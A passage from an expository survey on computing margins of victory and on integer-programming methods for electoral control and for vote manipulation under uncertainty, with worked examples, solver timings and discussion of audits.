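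A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and continues until there is enough evidence that the announced winner won, or until it becomes a full recount. How many ballots it has to check depends on the margin. Auditors who relied on the last-round margin in Aspen would have assumed that 162 ballots had to be wrong to change the result, when 35 were enough. Automatic recounts based on the last-round margin have the same problem. The federal seat of Fairfax had a recount in 2013 because its last-round margin was only four votes, but such a rule could easily miss a seat like Balmain.

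Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, propose judging voting rules partly by how easy they are to audit, which they measure by how hard the margin is to compute. This conflicts with the older idea of choosing rules that are hard to manipulate, because if finding the smallest attack that changes the result is hard, so is computing how close the election was.

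#### Lost and duplicate ballots

Officials sometimes know how many ballots went missing, but not what was on them. They then need to know how many added ballots it would take to change the result. To compute this, the program sets every m_r to 0 and lets the total number of ballots grow. An added ballot closes a gap by only 1, so the new bound no longer divides by 2. In the example with 86 ballots, an attacker who can only add ballots needs six, all for C.

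If at most L ballots are missing, the search can start with L + 1 as its upper bound, because attacks that need more than L ballots don't matter. If the search ends without finding an attack that needs L or fewer ballots, the missing ballots could not have changed the winner.

For duplicate votes, the program sets every q_r to 0 and minimises the number of ballots deleted. The Australian Electoral Commission investigated almost 19,000 cases of multiple voting in the 2013 federal election. In such cases officials may know how many ballots are invalid but not which ones. Changing a result can take fewer deletions than additions. For example, changing the winner of the 2014 election for mayor of Oakland would take 18,283 deletions or 20,402 additions.

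#### Changing a government

In 2015 the Liberal–National coalition won 54 of the 93 seats in the New South Wales lower house, where 47 make a majority. To take away that majority, an attacker would have to change the winner in eight seats. Choosing the eight with the smallest margins requires changing the fewest votes, 10,398 in total. Blom and colleagues put this below 0.1 per cent of the 4.56 million votes cast, but it is about 0.23 per cent.

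One of the eight is Lismore, where the last-round margin was 1,173 votes and the true margin was 209, so using the last-round figure would add 964 votes to the total. The last-round margin was wrong in five of the 93 seats.

To find the fewest changes that would give Labor a majority, the search considers only Labor candidates as possible new winners and otherwise works in the same way. In the seat of Sydney, changing 2,864 votes would have replaced the winner with an independent, but electing the Labor candidate would have taken 5,583. Labor needed 13 more seats for a majority, which would have taken 22,746 changed votes.

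### Elections with several seats

The *single transferable vote* (STV) extends instant runoff to several seats. To win a seat, a candidate needs a *quota* of votes, which is the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus 1. If no candidate has a quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out, as in instant runoff. If a candidate exceeds the quota, the surplus passes to other candidates. *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) studies a version of the rule in which all of the winner's ballots that rank another eligible candidate move on, each with a reduced weight called the *transfer value*.

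In one example, there are 60 ballots and two seats, so the quota is 21. Candidate c₁ has 26 first preferences and wins a seat with a surplus of 5. Of the 26 ballots, 20 rank nobody else and six rank c₃ next. Those six share the surplus, so the transfer value is 5/6, and c₃ rises from 9 votes to 14. Then c₂ drops out with 10 votes, which all go to c₃, who takes the second seat with 24 votes, ahead of c₄ with 15.

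The transfer value is why a linear program no longer works. Suppose someone adds c₄ as the second choice on one of the 20 ballots that rank only c₁. Seven ballots now share the surplus of 5, so the transfer value falls to 5/7. The six ballots for c₃ are then worth about 4.29 votes instead of 5, although they haven't changed. A second such change reduces this to 3.75. The first change takes about 0.71 votes from c₃ and the second about 0.54, whereas in a linear program each would have the same effect.

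In general, let u be the number of c₁'s ballots that rank nobody else, v the number with c₃ next and w the number with c₄ next. As long as the surplus is no larger than v + w, c₃ receives

v · (u + v + w − 21) / (v + w)

votes from c₁. The program has to multiply and divide its own variables, which makes it a *mixed-integer non-linear program*. Such programs are much harder to solve, and an election with several seats needs one for each possible sequence of wins and eliminations. By Blom and colleagues' count, n candidates and k seats allow up to n! times the number of ways to choose k candidates, which is 435 million for ten candidates and three seats.

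Building the sequences backwards is also less useful under STV. The final rounds of an instant runoff depend only on who is left, but under STV the weight of each ballot in those rounds depends on who has already won a seat and by how much. A later version of the algorithm (2019) therefore builds the sequences forwards from the first round.

Blom and colleagues could compute exact margins only for some small elections. For larger ones, they relaxed the problem to get lower bounds and constructed attacks to get upper bounds. Some of these attacks target the last seat. Once only one seat is left and no remaining candidate has a quota, the count continues as an ordinary instant runoff, so the single-seat algorithm can find the fewest ballot changes that would give that seat to someone else. Refinements published in January 2025 made the lower bounds faster to compute and, in many elections,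 higher.

For audits, a good lower bound on the margin is often enough. In the 2013 election for six Western Australian seats in the Australian Senate, a recount found that 1,375 ballots had gone missing. This put the result in doubt, and the state voted again in 2014. Blom and colleagues point out that the missing ballots could not have changed who was elected if the margin had been above 1,375.

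## Deleting voters or candidates with a commercial solver

With few candidates, control is fixed-parameter tractable under most rules, but the programs used to prove this are too large to run. Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, wrote much smaller programs for any number of voters and candidates and solved them with CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM. Most of the variables are 0 or 1 and record whether a particular voter or candidate stays. The organiser can only delete, and wants p to win outright with as few deletions as possible.

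### Deleting voters under approval voting

Let x_v be 1 if voter v stays and 0 if the organiser deletes them. The program is to

- maximise the sum of all the x_v
- subject to: for every rival c, the sum of x_v over the voters who approve p is at least 1 more than the same sum over the voters who approve c.

Each choice of values for the x_v determines a set of remaining voters, and it satisfies the constraints exactly when p wins outright. With n voters and m candidates, the program has n variables and m − 1 constraints.

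Suppose six voters cast these ballots:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b |
| 2 | b, c |
| 3 | a, c |
| 4 | p, a |
| 5 | p, b |
| 6 | p, c |

All four candidates have three approvals. Voters who approve both p and a rival cancel out of that rival's constraint, which leaves

- x₅ + x₆ − x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1 (p beats a)
- x₄ + x₆ − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 (p beats b)
- x₄ + x₅ − x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 (p beats c).

Adding the three constraints and halving the result gives (x₄ + x₅ + x₆) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 1½. The left side is a whole number, so it must be at least 2, which means at most one of voters 1, 2 and 3 can stay. Deleting voters 1 and 2 is enough, because p then has 3 approvals, a and c have 2 each, and b has 1. The linear relaxation would delete half of each of voters 1, 2 and 3, or 1½ voters in total.

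As in the weighted case in the section on bribery, the organiser never needs to delete a voter who approves p. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, therefore count only deletions of other voters. For each rival r, the organiser must delete at least s(r) − s(p) + 1 voters who approve r but not p, where s(x) is the number of voters who approve x. In the example, the organiser must delete at least one such voter for each of a, b and c.

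This problem is Set Cover, with each voter representing the set of rivals they approve. Bui and colleagues prove hardness by turning each set into a voter and adding enough supporters of p to give all the candidates the same score, so that the smallest successful deletion is also the smallest cover.

The same form allows the problem to be approximated in polynomial time. A known method for such covering programs deletes at most on the order of ln m times as many voters as necessary, and no polynomial-time method can improve on that order unless P equals NP. With few candidates, rounding gives a better guarantee. As in continuous bribery, the relaxation needs to split at most one voter per rival, so deleting every split voter entirely removes at most m − 2 more voters than necessary. With five candidates, that is at most three extra deletions, however large the electorate is.

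The program works for other rules with different coefficients. Under Borda, the coefficient of x_v in the constraint for c is the number of points v gives p minus the number v gives c. In a Condorcet election, where p must beat every rival in a pairwise contest, the coefficient is 1 if v ranks p above c and −1 otherwise.

### Deleting candidates under plurality

Suppose four voters rank a, b, p, three rank p, b, a, and two rank b, p, a. Under plurality, a wins with 4 votes to 3 for p and 2 for b. If the organiser deletes a, all four of a's ballots pass to b, who beats p by 6 to 3. If the organiser instead deletes b, who has the fewest votes, b's two ballots pass to p, who beats a by 5 to 4.

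The program needs to work out where each ballot goes. Let s_c be 1 if candidate c stays. Let t(v, c) be 1 if voter v's ballot counts for c, and let H(v, c) be the number of remaining candidates whom v ranks above c, which is a sum of the s variables. With s_p fixed at 1, the program maximises the sum of the s_c subject to

- H(v, c) ≤ m · (1 − t(v, c)) for every voter and candidate
- s_c ≤ t(v, c) + H(v, c) for every voter and candidate
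- the t(v, c) over all voters add up to at most n · s_c, for every rival c
- the t(v, p) over all voters add up to at least 1 more than the t(v, c), for every rival c.

If t(v, c) is 1, the first constraint requires that no candidate v prefers to c remains. If t(v, c) is 0, it requires only that H(v, c) be at most m, which is always true, so the constraint has no effect. The second constraint makes v's ballot count for c if c remains and no candidate v ranks above c does. The third ensures that a deleted rival gets no votes.

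For example, H(v, p) is s_b on the ballot b, p, a. The first constraint keeps t(v, p) at 0 while b remains, and the second makes it 1 once b is deleted.

The t variables link the ballots to the deletions. There are mn of them, or 50,000 for ten candidates and 5,000 voters. The large constant weakens the linear relaxation, as it does under Copeland. A smaller constant, the number of candidates whom v ranks above c, would also be correct and would rule out more fractional solutions.

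### A minimum inside the condition

Under maximin, a candidate's score is its support in its worst pairwise contest. Let N(c, d) be the number of voters who rank c above d after the organiser has deleted some voters. Then p wins outright if there is a number b such that N(p, c) ≥ b for every rival c, and each rival c has N(c, d) < b for at least one other candidate d.

The condition on p needs only the constraints b ≤ N(p, c) for every rival c. The condition on the rivals is an "or", which linear constraints cannot express directly, so Polyakovskiy and colleagues add a switch y(c, d) for each rival c and each opponent d:

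- N(c, d) ≤ b − 1 + n · (1 − y(c, d))
- for every rival c, the y(c, d) over all opponents d add up to at least 1.

Setting y(c, d) to 1 selects d as an opponent against whom c does badly enough. A single program with (m − 1)² of these binary variables, or nine for four candidates, therefore covers every combination of worst opponents, while the method for mixed attacks tries the combinations one at a time.

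The same device works for an organiser who wants to stop p from winning outright. At least one rival must then tie with p or finish ahead, so each rival gets a switch that turns on the constraint "p's lead over this rival is at most 0", and at least one switch must be on.

### A majority that changes size

Under Bucklin, a candidate's level is the smallest k for which more than half of the voters rank it among their top k, and here the candidate with the lowest level wins. Deleting voters changes the majority threshold, but the threshold is still linear because it is half the sum of the x_v, which counts the remaining voters.

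For each candidate c and level k, a switch z(c, k) records whether c has a majority at that level. Let R be the number of remaining voters and T(c, k) the number of them who rank c among their top k. The constraints are

- T(c, k) ≥ R/2 + ½ − n · (1 − z(c, k)), so the switch can be on only if c has a majority
- T(c, k) ≤ R/2 + n · z(c, k) for every rival, so a rival's switch must be on if it has one.

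At least one of p's switches must be on. Let q be the sum of k · z(p, k), which is p's level if just one switch is on. Then p must have a majority before every rival does:

q + 1 ≤ k · z(c, k) + n · (1 − z(c, k)) for every rival c and level k.

The last n is too small if there are more candidates than voters. Suppose there are three voters, whose ballots start with a, b, p; c, d, p; and e, f, p. Only p is among the top three on more than one ballot, so p already wins outright at level 3. But a has no majority at level 1, so the constraint for a and k = 1 becomes 3 + 1 ≤ 3, which is false. Deleting voters doesn't help, because p is third on every ballot, so the program has no solution. Replacing this n with m + 1 corrects the error.

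Deleting candidates under Bucklin requires the largest program. The remaining candidates move up the ballots, so the program has a variable for every combination of voter, candidate and level. With 242 candidates and five voters, there are 292,820 of these variables.

### Programs without voters

Under Copeland, a program for deleting candidates doesn't need to represent the ballots, because deleting a candidate doesn't change the pairwise results among the others. *Binary linear programming solutions and non-approximability for control problems in voting systems* (Gurski and Roos, 2014) had already used this for Copeland with 0 points for a tie and for Llull's version, which gives 1 point. Its programs have one variable per candidate and at most twice as many constraints as candidates.

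For Copeland, let e_c be 1 if the organiser deletes c. For every rival c, the constraint is

(number of remaining candidates c beats) − m · e_c < (number of remaining candidates p beats).

If c is deleted, the term m · e_c makes the left side so small that the constraint always holds. Suppose there are five candidates, p beats b and c, and a beats p and d. The constraint for a is

1 + (1 − e_d) − 5e_a < (1 − e_b) + (1 − e_c).

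Without deletions the inequality is 2 < 2, so p does not win outright. Deleting either a or d satisfies it. The program for Llull counts defeats instead of wins, and p must have fewer defeats than every remaining rival.

Gurski and Roos tested the programs with Matlab on ten random elections of each size, with up to about 1,000 candidates. Finding the fewest candidates to add took at most about two minutes. Deleting candidates was considerably slower, but the running time didn't grow exponentially in that range.

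### Solving times on real ballots

Polyakovskiy and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary desktop computer, using elections from the PrefLib collection. In every election, p was the first candidate listed in the file.

CPLEX ran the voter-deletion program for point totals on 331 elections with tied rankings, scored with Borda-like points. The largest electorate had 299,664 voters and five candidates. No election took more than 3.5 seconds, and all 331 together took 25 seconds. In 38 of them, CPLEX proved that the preferred candidate p couldn't win outright whichever voters were deleted.

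For the other rules, they used 627 elections in which every voter ranked all the candidates without ties. The table gives the longest time for any single election in each size group, and the total for all of them:

| | Under 10 candidates | 10–99 | 100–199 | 200 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of elections | 523 | 77 | 21 | 6 | 627 |
| Median number of voters | 21 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |
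| Condorcet, deleting voters | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | 5.5 s |
| Maximin, deleting voters | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | 2.0 s | 28 s | 117 s |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | 0.3 s | 4.7 s | 18 s | 93 s | 430 s |
| Plurality, deleting candidates | 7.4 s | 325 s | 0.5 s | 2.2 s | 407 s |
| Bucklin, deleting candidates | 470 s | 1.4 h | 16 min | 8.5 h | about 28 h |

CPLEX solved every program, either finding an optimal deletion or proving that none exists. Deleting candidates under Bucklin was by far the slowest problem, though 433 of the 627 elections took less than a second. If the code used the printed constant, some of the Bucklin results may include unnecessary deletions. This could affect all 21 elections with 100–199 candidates, which have only four or five voters each, and at least half of the elections with 10–99.

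Deleting voters in Condorcet elections is the fastest problem in the table, and CPLEX always took less than a tenth of a second. It is also one of the hardest in theory. Bui and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio for it unless P equals NP.

### Which elections were easy anyway

Polyakovskiy and colleagues conclude that NP-hardness does not reliably protect against this kind of control. Their evidence supports this for the elections they tested, but most of those elections are small in at least one dimension, and simpler methods would also have solved many of them.

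The slowest plurality election took 325 seconds to solve. It had 50,000 pairs of voter and candidate, which matches PrefLib's survey of 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi. With ten candidates, there are only 512 sets of rivals to delete, and a computer could try them all in seconds at most by reading about 2.6 million ballots. The 523 elections with fewer than ten candidates have at most 256 such sets. The largest electorate in this group had 14,081 voters but only three candidates, so a program for deleting voters would need six variables instead of 14,081 if it counted voters by type.

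The elections with 100–199 candidates are easy for a different reason. They have only four or five voters, so an organiser deleting voters could check every possible set of voters to keep, at most 32 in all. Deleting candidates can still be hard when there are few voters. According to *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025), it is NP-complete with only six voters under Copeland and ten under Llull.

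The tests therefore provide little evidence about elections with many candidates and many voters, where hardness would be most likely to show. How much this matters depends on which elections need protecting. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes typical political elections as having 2 to 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters. PrefLib's elections with few voters and many candidates include sports competitions and search-engine rankings, where a "voter" may be a race or a search engine. The fast solving times are relevant to contests with few candidates, but the theorems about few candidates would already lead one to expect them. Real voters also often rank only some of the candidates, and the 627 elections include no such ballots.

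Random elections have a similar problem. Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, ran the first experiments on NP-hard control. They did not use integer programs, and their algorithms often succeeded on random ballots. Running times can depend heavily on the ballots, although Gurski and Roos argue that uniformly random ballots suit their experiments because the experiments measure only running times. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) reports that an integer program for finding Dodgson winners was much slower on one unusual family of artificial elections than on more typical ones.

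An attack that a solver finds quickly may also be too large to carry out. For example, p might win only if the organiser removes half the electorate. Polyakovskiy and colleagues report how long CPLEX took, but not how many voters or candidates it deleted.

### Removing projects from a city budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. The usual greedy rule goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that still fits in the budget. An organiser may want to know the fewest projects to remove so that project p gets funded.

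*Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Schierreich and Sornat, 2026) uses integer programming for one theorem. It groups projects with the same number of approvals and the same cost into blocks. In a smallest successful deletion, for each block, either the rule funds every project left in it, or the money runs short partway through and the organiser deletes nothing from it.

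Suppose the budget is 10, three popular projects cost 4 each, and p costs 3 and comes last. The rule funds two popular projects and has 2 left, so p fails. Deleting one popular project doesn't help p, because the rule still funds the other two. The organiser must delete enough popular projects that the rule can fund all the remaining ones and still have 3 left for p. If x of them are deleted, this requires 10 − 4 · (3 − x) ≥ 3, so x must be at least 2.

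The algorithm tries every combination of cases and solves one integer program for each. The program's variables are the number of projects deleted or funded in each block and the money left after that block. With n voters and c different costs, there are at most (n + 1) · c blocks, so by Lenstra's theorem the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in n and c together. This result requires a tie-breaking rule that keeps projects of equal cost and approval next to each other.

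Schierreich and Sornat did not test the program with a solver, and its guarantee is useless with thousands of voters. They also give an algorithm that does not use integer programming. Its parameters are the number of different costs and the number of deletions, both of which they expect to be small in practice. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, had shown that the problem is NP-complete with only two voters when costs can have many digits, but solvable in polynomial time when the costs are written in unary.

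## Manipulating without knowing the other votes

All the programs so far assume the coalition knows the honest ballots. A real coalition has at best a poll, past results or a guess, and ballots that only just succeed against an estimate can fail if it is slightly wrong. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) give the coalition a probability distribution over the honest ballots and look for the ballots that make its favourite, p, most likely to win. Their method works with any distribution from which a computer can draw random elections. They assume that ties go against p.

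### One set of ballots for many possible elections

The method draws T sample elections from the distribution and finds a single set of ballots that makes p win as many of them as possible. The share of samples that p wins estimates the probability of success.

Suppose there are r manipulators and j-th place is worth α_j points. Let s_t(c) be candidate c's honest score in sample t. All the manipulators rank p first, and x(c, j) counts those who put rival c in place j, as in the Borda program. The switch w_t is 1 if p wins in sample t and 0 otherwise. The program is to

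- maximise the sum of all the w_t
- subject to: the x(c, j) are non-negative whole numbers that add up to r for each rival and for each place below first, so that they can be split into ballots;
- for every sample t and rival c, s_t(p) + r · α₁ − s_t(c) − (the sum over j of α_j · x(c, j)) is at least 1 − M · (1 − w_t).

The constant M is large enough to switch off the last group of constraints when w_t is 0. With n honest voters, Lu and colleagues use M = α₁ · (n + r).

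The variables x(c, j) do not depend on t, because the coalition must choose its votes before it knows which election is the real one. With nine candidates and 500 samples, the program has 64 counts, 500 switches and about 4,000 constraints. Lu and colleagues also include a continuous variable for each pair of sample and rival, but leaving these out doesn't change the answer.

Many samples can be discarded before solving, either because p loses even if every manipulator ranks the strongest rival last or because p wins even if they all rank that rival second. The program also counts samples that p would have won without any help, so Lu and colleagues subtract these to get the probability that the manipulation changes the result.

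### A case with three samples

Suppose eight manipulators face 20 honest voters in a Borda election with three candidates, and the coalition draws three samples:

| Honest points | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Sample 2 | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| Sample 3 | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| Average | 23 | 23 | 14 |

All eight manipulators rank p first, which gives p 16 points. Let x of them put a second and y put b second. Against the average election, p finishes on 30, a on 23 + x and b on 23 + y. The best choice is x = y = 4, which puts p 3 points ahead of both rivals. This choice loses all three samples:

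| Ballots | Sample 1: a, b, p | Sample 2: a, b, p | Sample 3: a, b, p | Samples p wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, y = 4 | 32, 23, 29 | 31, 24, 29 | 18, 34, 32 | 0 |
| x = 0, y = 8 | 28, 27, 29 | 27, 28, 29 | 14, 38, 32 | 2 |
| x = 8, y = 0 | 36, 19, 29 | 35, 20, 29 | 22, 30, 32 | 1 |

Under the program's constraints, p can win at most two samples. Setting w₁ to 1 requires x = 0, setting w₂ to 1 requires x ≤ 1, and setting w₃ to 1 requires y ≤ 1. Since x + y = 8, p can't win sample 3 together with either of the others, and x = 0 is the only way to win both samples 1 and 2.

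The average is misleading because a and b are tied in it, while in each sample only one of them is a strong rival to p. An even split gives that rival four points, which can let it beat p.

### When the coalition can do without the program

Under plurality, every manipulator votes for p. Lu and colleagues also find the best ballots directly for some rules when all honest rankings are equally likely. Under k-approval, for example, each manipulator approves p, and together they spread their other approvals as evenly as possible over the rivals.

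Their *Appendix* (2012) proves this by counting, starting with the veto rule. Suppose there are six honest voters, two of whom veto p, and the other four are equally likely to veto a or b. A coalition of two wants p to have the fewest vetoes, so a and b must get at least three each. They share six vetoes in total, so each must get exactly three. If the manipulators veto one rival each, the honest voters must split 2–2 between a and b, which happens in 6 of 16 equally likely cases. If both veto a, the honest voters must split 1–3, which happens in 4. An even split is the most likely, so the coalition succeeds most often when it balances its vetoes.

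For Borda, they have such a result only for three candidates and an even number of manipulators. In that case, the best strategy is to split the second places between the other two candidates either equally or with a difference of two.

These results assume uniformly random ballots, a model that Lu and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. For other distributions, they use the integer linear program and have no polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is NP-hard for scoring rules in general, because with a single sample under Borda it is the same as manipulation with known votes, which is NP-hard.

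Under k-approval, manipulation is easy when the votes are known, but finding the best ballot for a list of samples is NP-hard even for one manipulator. The proof is a reduction from the clique problem. Each vertex of a graph becomes a rival, and each edge becomes a sample in which p is tied with the rivals at its two ends and ahead of everyone else. The manipulator approves p and k − 1 rivals, and p wins a sample outright only if neither of the tied rivals is approved. The best ballot therefore leaves out the m − k rivals with the most edges among them, which shows whether the graph has a clique of size m − k.

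With few candidates, the coalition can try every possible combination of counts. In the example there are only nine.

### How many samples are enough

The best ballots for the samples may not be the best for the whole distribution. Lu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the loss in success probability is at most ε if

T ≥ C · (r·m·ln(r·m) + r² + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

for some constant C. The number of honest voters doesn't appear. (The published inequality says only that the program's ballots are at most ε *better* than the best ones, which is always true. The same number of samples also gives the useful direction.)

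For k-approval, their formula has explicit constants. With nine candidates, 10 manipulators and k = 3, it requires about 6 million samples to come within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. By a simpler argument, about 14,000 are enough. The coalition can divide its 20 spare approvals among eight rivals in fewer than 900,000 ways, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that this smaller sample is enough to estimate all of them closely at once. The same argument gives about 27,000 samples for Borda.

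Lu and colleagues used 500 samples in their experiments, which is too few for a useful guarantee. The evidence that their ballots work comes instead from testing them on other elections.

### How often manipulation succeeds

All the experiments use Borda and 10 manipulators. The real data come from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had nine candidates and 29,989 ballots, 3,800 of them complete rankings. Lu and colleagues fitted a probability model to 3,000 random ballots, to represent a coalition that had polled intensively. They computed the manipulators' best ballots using 500 samples from the model, then tested them on 1,000 elections drawn from the complete rankings, with 100 to 1,000 honest voters each.

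Manipulation often succeeded when the coalition's favourite was predicted to finish first or second, but much less often when the favourite was predicted to finish fifth. The model's predictions were reasonably accurate. Solving the program took 29 seconds on average with 100 honest voters, and less than half a second with 200 or more.

Another set of experiments uses the *Mallows model*, in which each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of a shared reference ranking. A ranking that reverses d pairs of candidates has a probability proportional to φ^d. A small φ means that voters mostly agree, and φ = 1 makes all rankings equally likely. These are some of the results for six candidates:

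| φ | Favourite's place in the reference ranking | Success, 100 honest voters | Average welfare loss | Success, 300 honest voters | Average welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2nd | 46% | 3.2% | under 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 1st | 19% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2nd | 68% | 4.0% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 1 | any | 46% | 1.9% | 26% | 0.4% |

The candidate at the top of the reference ranking has a low success rate because it usually wins anyway.

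Earlier work had found that a coalition needs roughly √n members to have a good chance of success. For example, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that a coalition of that size that knows all the votes succeeds about half the time. Ten manipulators among 100 uniformly random voters do about as well, succeeding 46 per cent of the time. But ten manipulators also succeed 17 per cent of the time against 600 such voters, where √n is about 24.

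### Success and harm

Lu and colleagues call the welfare loss in the table *regret*. Counting only the honest ballots, they take the score of the candidate who would have won without the manipulators, subtract the actual winner's score, and divide the difference by the first score. The largest average loss was about 4 per cent, and just over 3 per cent in the Dublin data, so they conclude that the damage is slight and often negligible.

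A manipulation that often succeeds can do little harm, because manipulation is most likely to work when the coalition's favourite was already close to winning. If the favourite trails by one point in every sample, the coalition succeeds every time, but each success elects a candidate with only one honest point fewer than the original winner. In the three-sample case, the best ballots succeed in only two of the three samples, but they elect a candidate with 13 honest points instead of one with 28 or 27.

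The loss is small partly because the coalition is small. Under Borda, r manipulators can improve p's position against a rival by at most r · (m − 1) points, so they cannot elect p if p trails by more than that. The honest winner's score is at least the average, n · (m − 1)/2. The relative loss in any one election is therefore below 2r/n, whatever the number of candidates. For 10 manipulators, this limit is 20 per cent with 100 honest voters and 2 per cent with 1,000. The measured averages are well below these limits, but the experiments do not cover coalitions larger than a tenth of the honest electorate. In the three-sample case, with eight manipulators and 20 honest voters, the loss is more than half.

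The finding also depends on treating Borda points as welfare. Lu and colleagues defend this for settings such as hiring or group recommendations, where the quality of the choice matters most. They accept that the probability of manipulation is the right measure if the only concern is whether the rightful winner is elected. A small loss of points also doesn't show how many voters end up worse off. *Vote with your head* measures that directly for plurality and finds that in many settings a clear majority gains from strategic voting. Lu and colleagues tested only one rule with a single coalition, so they leave open what happens when several groups manipulate at once.

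### Polls and partial knowledge

In real polling data, the best plan for a poll can also differ from a plan that usually works. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, studied a ranked poll of 801 people on the 13 candidates for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, counted by instant runoff. They computed the fewest added ballots that would get a candidate into the final two with Donald Trump. For Vivek Ramaswamy, the smallest addition was 1.25 per cent more ballots, all for Chris Christie, who would then outlast Nikki Haley before being eliminated himself. Adding ballots for Ramaswamy instead would have taken 4.25 per cent.

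They then drew new samples of respondents from the poll. Ramaswamy reached the last two in 24 per cent of these samples without any added ballots, and in only 39 per cent with the plan that always worked on the original poll. Plans in which candidates add votes mainly for themselves worked more consistently across samples, but often needed more added ballots.

Sampling can be difficult when the coalition knows some facts about the real election, because the sampled elections must match those facts. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, point out that there are few possible orders of the candidates by first-place votes, so enough random elections will match a given order, but there are so many possible sets of pairwise margins that a match may be very rare. They instead trained more than 100,000 neural networks to choose one manipulator's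 ballot directly from such information, in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks learned to manipulate Borda profitably when they were given only who beats whom in each pairwise contest. They did much worse under instant runoff, although a manipulator with full information could gain a good deal there. The paper leaves open what happens when every voter manipulates this way and how much that would harm society.

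A briber can also be uncertain about the bribed voters. In *Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty* (2018), any bribed vote may go uncounted, and the briber tries to maximise the probability of winning within a budget.

#### Without probabilities

A coalition may not trust any single distribution. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) gives each plurality voter a set of possible distributions. A cautious voter changes their vote only if the expected gain is not negative under any of them and is positive under at least one. The sampling program could do something similar by drawing samples from each distribution and maximising the lowest success rate, which takes one more variable.

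Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, drop probabilities altogether. Their manipulators know only part of each honest ranking, and the rest could be anything consistent with it. They distinguish three goals:

- *weak* manipulation: p wins in at least one possible election;
- *strong* manipulation: p wins in every possible election;
- *opportunistic* manipulation: p wins in every possible election where some ballots of the coalition could make p win.

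If the three samples above were the only possible elections, the coalition could achieve only the weak goal, because it could win any one of them but not all three with the same ballots.

Under Borda, the strong goal is easy for one manipulator, while the other two goals are hard even if each ballot leaves the order of only a few pairs open. The strong goal is easier because each rival can be considered separately, and only its largest possible lead over p matters. The problem therefore reduces to manipulation against a single list of leads. In the example, the largest leads are 15 points for a and 14 for b. Under Copeland, even the strong goal is hard for one manipulator.

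*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) calls a manipulation *safe* if it never gives the voter a worse result than sincere voting, whatever the unknown ballots are, and sometimes gives a better one. How many other ballots a voter must know to manipulate safely depends on the voting rule. With 100 voters and five candidates, a safe manipulation under plurality requires knowing at least 51 other ballots. Under veto, about 20 can be enough. If those ballots contain so many vetoes against the voter's least favourite candidate that this candidate cannot win, the voter can safely veto someone else.

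Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, extends this to rules that use only each voter's first choice. If such a rule treats voters equally, elects any unanimous choice and never drops a winner who gains a vote, knowing half of the ballots, rounded up, is enough for a safe manipulation in some election. When there are more voters than candidates, the rule that keeps the status quo unless the vote is unanimous can be manipulated in fewer elections than any comparable rule. Yet knowing a single ballot can be enough to manipulate it safely, because if that voter has ruled out the manipulator's favourite, joining them on a compromise can only help.
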